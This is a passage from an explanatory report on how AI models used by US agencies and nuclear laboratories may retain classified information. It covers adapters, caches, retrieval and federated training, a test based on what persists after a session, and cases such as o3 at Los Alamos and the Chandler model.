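| Context distillation | New weights or an adapter, and a file of questions and answers | Training to match answers given with the documents in context | Changed, unless training is limited to an adapter |
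| Trained cache | File of keys and values | Training on the text or on questions about it | Unchanged |
| Document-to-adapter | Adapter for each document | A hypernetwork computes it from the document | Unchanged, unless someone merges the adapter |
| Direct editing | New weight file | An AI model writes changes based on examples | Changed |
| PatchKV | Reduced cache and a weight change | An equation fitted to the model's activations | Changed in the running model |
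| Test-time training | Updated memory or adapter | Each text or correction can change it | Partly changed, or unchanged if updates go to an adapter |
| Tuned search model | New embedding model or a small addition to one | Training on passages, links between them or users' clicks | Language model unchanged |

### A test based on what persists

A rule against training on classified documents would miss some of these methods. A hypernetwork makes an adapter without a training run on the document, PatchKV solves an equation, and an AI editor writes new numbers. An agency could instead ask whether anything that depends on the documents persists after the session and, if so, whether it is separate from the base weights.

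The two imaginary networks from the information-flow argument make the first part of this test precise. Their documents differ only in the temperature at which the valve sticks, 412 or 431 kelvin. Staff end the sessions and clear the caches, then compare every file that remains. Any file that differs between the networks depends on the temperature.

If nothing new persists, the weights contain no more of the agency's secrets than they did on arrival. If a separate adapter or trained cache persists, the same is true of the base weights, but the new file needs the same protection as the reports, at least until someone reviews it. If the change persists in the base weights, the whole weight file needs that protection. The test works for trained caches and separate adapters, whatever their makers call the process that produced them.

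PatchKV is harder to categorize because it may merge a temporary change into the model's weights. If the software alters only the copy in memory, the file on the drive still passes a hash check while the running model contains information from the document. That change could last for months if the server isn't restarted, and software that saves the running model would write the altered weights to a drive. Subtracting the change afterward doesn't reliably undo it, because rounding can leave small differences that also depend on the document. Staff should instead restart the model from a verified file.

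Merging documents can cause trouble even when the base weights never change. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the compact codes for several documents into one and generates a single adapter from it. The adapter is separate from the base model, but if it combines Orchard and Quarry reports, only the eight people with access to both may use it. Devine and colleagues instead join adapter pieces end to end, so staff could in principle remove one report's piece later if the software had processed each report separately. An agency therefore also needs to check whether material from different compartments stays separate.

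Information can also persist within a session. Chlon and Huang point out that after a passage is deleted from the middle of a context, the cache entries for all the later text still contain information from it. Telling the model to ignore the passage isn't enough. If a user loses access to Orchard halfway through a conversation, the software has to discard every cache entry from the first Orchard passage onward, along with any answers based on Orchard passages.

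This test can flag files that reveal nothing secret, as can a rule that a model inherits the classification of its training data. A classifier therefore still has to judge the files the test flags.

An agency could use document-to-adapter methods without retaining anything from the documents. When the engineer asks about the valve, the search filter would select the reports the engineer is allowed to read, and the hypernetwork would generate adapters from those reports alone. The server would hold the adapters in memory without merging them into the model's weights, then delete them when the session ended. The agency would lose much of the saving from making an adapter once and reusing it, but the weights would need no more review than they do with ordinary retrieval.

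## How governments and laboratories have used each method

Public information about AI on classified networks comes mainly from company announcements, laboratory newsletters, interviews with officials and a few heavily redacted contracts. These sources show that US agencies have run commercial models on secret material since 2024, but usually don't mention changing the weights. For training, they describe only one joint project at three nuclear weapons laboratories and one Pentagon plan. They rarely state which files remain after a session, so applying the persistence test to a real system involves some guesswork.

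### A static model for US intelligence

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said that about 10,000 people could in theory use the service.

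Chappell made the information-flow argument for keeping the model static. Chappell said it could read files but not learn from them, which would keep it "clean." The company did not want it to learn from users' questions "and then somehow reveal that information."

This is the clearest public statement that a supplier chose frozen weights for secrecy. But it is the supplier's account of its own product, published five days after the service went live and before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it. It also covers only the weights, and Manson doesn't mention logs or caches, or whether the system searched a document store or only read files that users gave it. Enforcing need-to-know among 10,000 users would depend on permission filters and separate caches, which a static model doesn't provide.

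### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, would share Venado. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a careful review of nuclear uses and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

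That May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 account of a visit to the laboratory. Scientists at first used the system for many kinds of research. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 there for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

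The guards were protecting OpenAI's property, because the company had never published o3's weights. Once Venado joined the classified network, storage rules like the NSA's also gave the government a reason to control the copy of the weights on Venado, even if they hadn't changed.

According to Vox, the move also cut off a number of scientific projects, which was one big reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. Freezing the weights would not have let Venado serve both kinds of research at once, because classified data would still have passed through its drives and memory.

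Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's states that o3's weights are frozen, but both describe deploying or running the model, not training it, so it is reasonable to infer that the weights do not change. However, one sentence in the Vox article says that results from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence" that helps to maintain the weapons. If this refers to o3, the copy at Los Alamos almost certainly depends on Restricted Data. But the article does not name the model or attribute the statement to anyone at the laboratory. The sentence may refer to other models, or use "training data" loosely for anything an AI system can read.

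The article also says the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, without explaining how. That could mean a search system, files that scientists upload or text that they paste into a question. The model probably can't reach all of the laboratory's nuclear data, because the laboratory keeps some of it on tapes and off any network that users can access.

### Retrieval platforms in defense

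Companies that sell retrieval systems to the US military advertise that their systems keep the model separate from the documents. German describes Ask Sage, one of the largest of these companies, whose software lets staff question approved commercial models and get answers from their own restricted documents. In April 2026, about 14,000 teams at 27 government agencies subscribed to it, and the Defense Department accounted for around 65 percent of its business. Raymond's company, Unstructured, converts files into searchable text for such systems, including some files in unusual classified formats.

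German's example of a secure system is an assistant that serves an analyst who works on Iraq and has its own library of permitted documents, much like the separate indexes for Orchard and Quarry. The example does not describe a particular agency's system, and German doesn't report how many of the 14,000 teams use Ask Sage with classified documents.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform handles only unclassified work. It opened in December 2025, and officials later said that more than a million people had signed on. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing. An official told Vincent in September that other software could not connect to the platform, so staff could not build agents on it or use it inside their email. The introduction to Vincent's article calls the new models "military-tuned,"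 but the article doesn't explain whether they were trained on military documents or only given different instructions.

The commercial models on the classified networks have changed quickly. On May 1, 2026, the department signed new agreements to put models there. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports eight. The department was already using Anthropic's Claude models for classified work, but the two had fallen out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move to other suppliers was about 90 percent complete by September 10. He told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake because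 the leading developer can change from month to month.

Retrieval makes it simpler to change suppliers under the classification rules. Staff can load another developer's weights and leave the documents, index and permissions as they are. An adapter trained for Claude would not work with a GPT model, because the two models have different weight matrices. The agency would have to train and protect a new adapter, and either destroy the old one or keep guarding it. Vincent doesn't say whether any of the systems that moved used fine-tuned models, but moving most of them within months would have been harder if each had depended on one.

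### What happens to the weights afterward

When a contract ends, someone has to return, destroy or keep the copy of the supplier's weights on the classified network. No published account of Microsoft's system or of Venado specifies which will happen. Vincent describes the work that moved away from Anthropic, but not what happened to the copies of Claude previously used for it.

Contracts might answer the question, but few are public. Biddle (2026) used a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Many pages are heavily redacted. Only one contract in the set, with OpenAI, covers deployment on a classified network, and the government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other companies.

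It is unclear whether the Pentagon receives the weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said more about whether the four companies had supplied them. OpenAI says its 2026 agreement allows only cloud deployment and keeps the company's safety software in place and cleared OpenAI staff involved. These terms suggest that the department uses the model as a service and doesn't hold weights it can freely run or modify, but OpenAI doesn't say so directly. The cleared staff could also become a feedback channel of the kind described earlier.

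For a frozen copy, destruction seems the most likely outcome, since the developer already has an identical file. No published contract confirms this.

A fine-tuned copy would be harder to deal with because the developer's trade secrets and the government's classified information would be in the same file, and neither side could take the file without taking the other's secrets. A separate adapter would avoid part of this problem, because the agency could delete the base model when the contract ended and keep the adapter. To use the adapter again, the agency would need another copy of the same base model.

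### A shared model for three nuclear laboratories

The best-documented training project is Chandler, a model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (December 2025) describes it as a prototype. A computing program at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration funded the project. The project's web page, Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, says the aim is to develop models for nuclear deterrence and shorten modernization, which takes a decade or more.

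Each laboratory has documents that it cannot easily give to the others, so they use federated learning. In the version called federated averaging, a server sends the same weights to all three. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents and returns the new weights. The server averages the three copies, one weight at a time, and sends out the result for the next round. The standard formula is

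$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{n_k}{n}\, W_t^{(k)}$$

W_t^(k) is laboratory k's weights after training in round t, n_k is the amount of data it trained on, and n is the total across the three laboratories. If the amounts are equal, this is an ordinary average. For example, if one weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.56 at Sandia, 0.53 at Los Alamos and 0.47 at Livermore, all three start the next round with 0.52.

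The team also considered swarm learning, in which the laboratories exchange weights directly and one chosen at random averages them. Carlson (2026) explains in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that larger models needed too much memory for this, since one copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 130 gigabytes. The choice also affects secrecy, because each laboratory would sometimes receive the others' individual weights with swarm learning, while only the server receives them with federated averaging.

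Carlson lists two sets of training documents. One is about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted on the public site arXiv since January 2024, after the original training data cutoff for the Llama models the team used. The team split this set among the three laboratories. Because the papers are public, the team could also train a model on all of them in one place and compare it with the federated one.

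The second set is the laboratories' own data, and the amount varies among the three laboratories. Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens. At four characters per token, that is roughly 600 megabytes of plain text, or 75 megabytes when well compressed, which is far below the capacity estimated earlier for a model with 8 billion weights.

The team started from Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added an Nvidia model with 30 billion. All the base models are public, which would help an attacker who stole the trained weights. The team has also tried reinforcement learning, which improved the results but cost much more. Reinforcement learning would presumably supplement ordinary training on the documents rather than replace it, so the earlier experiment with planted secrets is little reassurance.

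### Whether Chandler has learned classified documents

No public source says Chandler's training included classified documents, but officials have said they want to train models on such documents. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA program, told Sandia Lab News that the agency needs "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets."

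*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent account of the work. It reports that the team moved its training system onto larger classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, and then trained models on proprietary data from all three laboratories. According to an appendix, nobody outside NNSA facilities can reproduce "the classified portion" of the work.

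This makes it likely, but not certain, that some of the training data was classified. "Proprietary" is not a classification level, and the phrase in the appendix could refer to unclassified documents on classified machines. The published measurements of training speed come from the public papers.

If the documents were classified, the averaged weights would need protection suited to all three sets, and a derivative classifier at Sandia might have to consider Livermore secrets they had never seen.

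### What the exchanged weights carry

Federated learning keeps the documents in place, but it works only if the weights carry something learned from them. Kotevska and colleagues describe a test on four supercomputers at three other Energy Department laboratories. Each machine received a different part of a public chemistry dataset, and all four fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Over eight rounds of averaging, the shared model's error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37. On the usual scale, that is a rise in the typical probability of the right token from 25 to 69 percent. The shared model also did better than any model trained on one machine's data alone, most likely because it had also learned from the other machines' data.

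Averaging combines the laboratories' contributions but does not erase them. In the earlier example, anyone with access to the server can subtract the starting value, 0.50, from Livermore's 0.47 to see how much Livermore's training changed that weight. Los Alamos knows only the average and its own value, so it can calculate that the other two values add up to 1.03, but not what each one is. An intruder on the server could save each laboratory's weights from every round and compare them with that round's starting weights.

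Secure aggregation can hide each participant's contribution. The participants disguise their weights with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds them up, so the server learns only the total. Kotevska and colleagues recommend combining it with encryption, differential privacy and protected hardware. They don't say which of these the three weapons laboratories use, only that the laboratories exchange nothing but weights, through encrypted connections, and rely on other controls and release reviews to manage the remaining risk.

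They also acknowledge that nobody has validated a method for measuring how much information shared weights leak in systems of this size. In Bossy and colleagues' much smaller experiment, federated models still reproduced some hospital records.

A memorandum of understanding between program executives at the laboratories allows the exchange. Jen Gaudioso, the program's director at Sandia, says the memorandum covers data management and the transfer of weights. The laboratories would have less need for rules on transferring weights if they considered the weights harmless. Sandia describes the agreement as applying to the three laboratories, and nothing published suggests that it allows them to release the weights to anyone else.

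Any participant with a copy of the shared model could also leak it. Kotevska and colleagues discuss a watermarking method that could trace a leaked copy to the participant responsible. In a demonstration with ten participants, the method identified the source almost perfectly. However, the demonstration used a standard collection of small images, a very different case from a language model trained on weapons reports. Even if the method works for such a model, it can help investigators only after a leak.

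According to Sandia Lab News, the laboratories are still researching how to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." Even if they succeed, the weights could still be classified, because a model can reveal a fact without reproducing the text it was trained on.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would use copies of the companies' models in a secure data center approved for classified projects. The department would remain the sole owner of the data, though company staff with clearances might see some of it in rare cases. OpenAI and xAI were the likely suppliers.

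Working on copies would leave the commercial versions unchanged. The reported plan leaves open who would own the trained weights, what classification level they would have, and whether the companies could use lessons from the training, such as which settings worked best, in their commercial models.

By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the training had started. Reports on the department's classified AI work between May and September cover agreements to run models and the change of suppliers. But the capacity for such training may be growing. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, and Leidos, a defense contractor, agreed in July to run CoreWeave's cloud inside secure facilities for intelligence and defense agencies. The same processors can run models or train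 them, so the agreement doesn't show which the agencies intend to do.

### The case for training and the case against it

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the Chandler project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often give poor answers to questions about the NNSA's work because they have never had access to the specialized data. Supporters of training cite this weakness, and it is a good reason to give a model the data, but retrieval can do that too.

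Carlson argues that a jointly trained model could give all three laboratories useful knowledge from one another's datasets without moving the documents. The datasets are hard to share, which limits what a retrieval system can offer. The strength of this argument depends on why a laboratory can't share a document.

| Reason a user at another laboratory can't get the report | What retrieval could do | What joint training could do |
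|---|---|---|
| The user is not entitled to know what it says | Withhold it | Reveal it anyway |
| The user may know, but the file has to stay where it is | Search at the home laboratory and send only permitted passages | Answer without a live connection between laboratories |
| The user may know its general lessons but not its details | Supply a summary that someone has cleared | Pass on the lessons, if the model hasn't also learned the details |

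Training a model on information its user isn't entitled to see gets around the restriction. If the only obstacle is where the file is stored, training can be legitimate, but the laboratories could also connect their search systems. They already have connections for exchanging weights, although sending passages from documents would need separate approval.

Training is most useful when only the general lessons can be shared. A model trained on hundreds of reports about sticking valves might learn which designs fail in heat, and could help an engineer who isn't allowed to read those reports. Retrieval would do this poorly, because it gives the model only a few passages at a time and the pattern may not appear in any of them. But someone would have to show that the model had learned the pattern without learning the individual temperatures in the reports, and the laboratories have not reported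 a way to do that.

Critics mainly worry about who will use the trained model. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* that the information would be unlikely to become public, since the trained models would be for military use only. But people inside the department could get information they aren't cleared to see, for example if everyone used the same model. Raymond made the same point about intelligence agencies in the warning about compartments quoted earlier.

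This objection is strong against a single model for a whole department and weaker against a model whose users are all allowed to read everything in its training data. Chandler could meet this condition if the laboratories limited it to people with access to all three sets of documents, but the published descriptions don't say who may use it. Such a limit would also make Chandler much less useful to people without that access, and Carlson's argument is about those people.

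Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told German that a model that gets enough information "knows too much," while one that gets too little can't do its job. Retrieval reduces this problem, because the system can draw on different documents for each user, but doesn't remove it. An analyst whose permitted documents lack the answer will still get a poor response, and may ask for wider access.

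Some of these speakers have an interest in the outcome. Raymond's company prepares documents for retrieval systems, while Hammond and Rajamanickam work on the program that is building the trained model. Their arguments may still be right, but none of them has published a comparison of retrieval and training on the same classified questions.

If the laboratories followed Hammond's call to "consistently retrain" models by retraining once a month, they would create twelve new sets of weights a year, besides the copies exchanged during training. Each set would need protection, and a separate review before release. With retrieval, staff would update the document store and its index instead, and the weights would need no new review.
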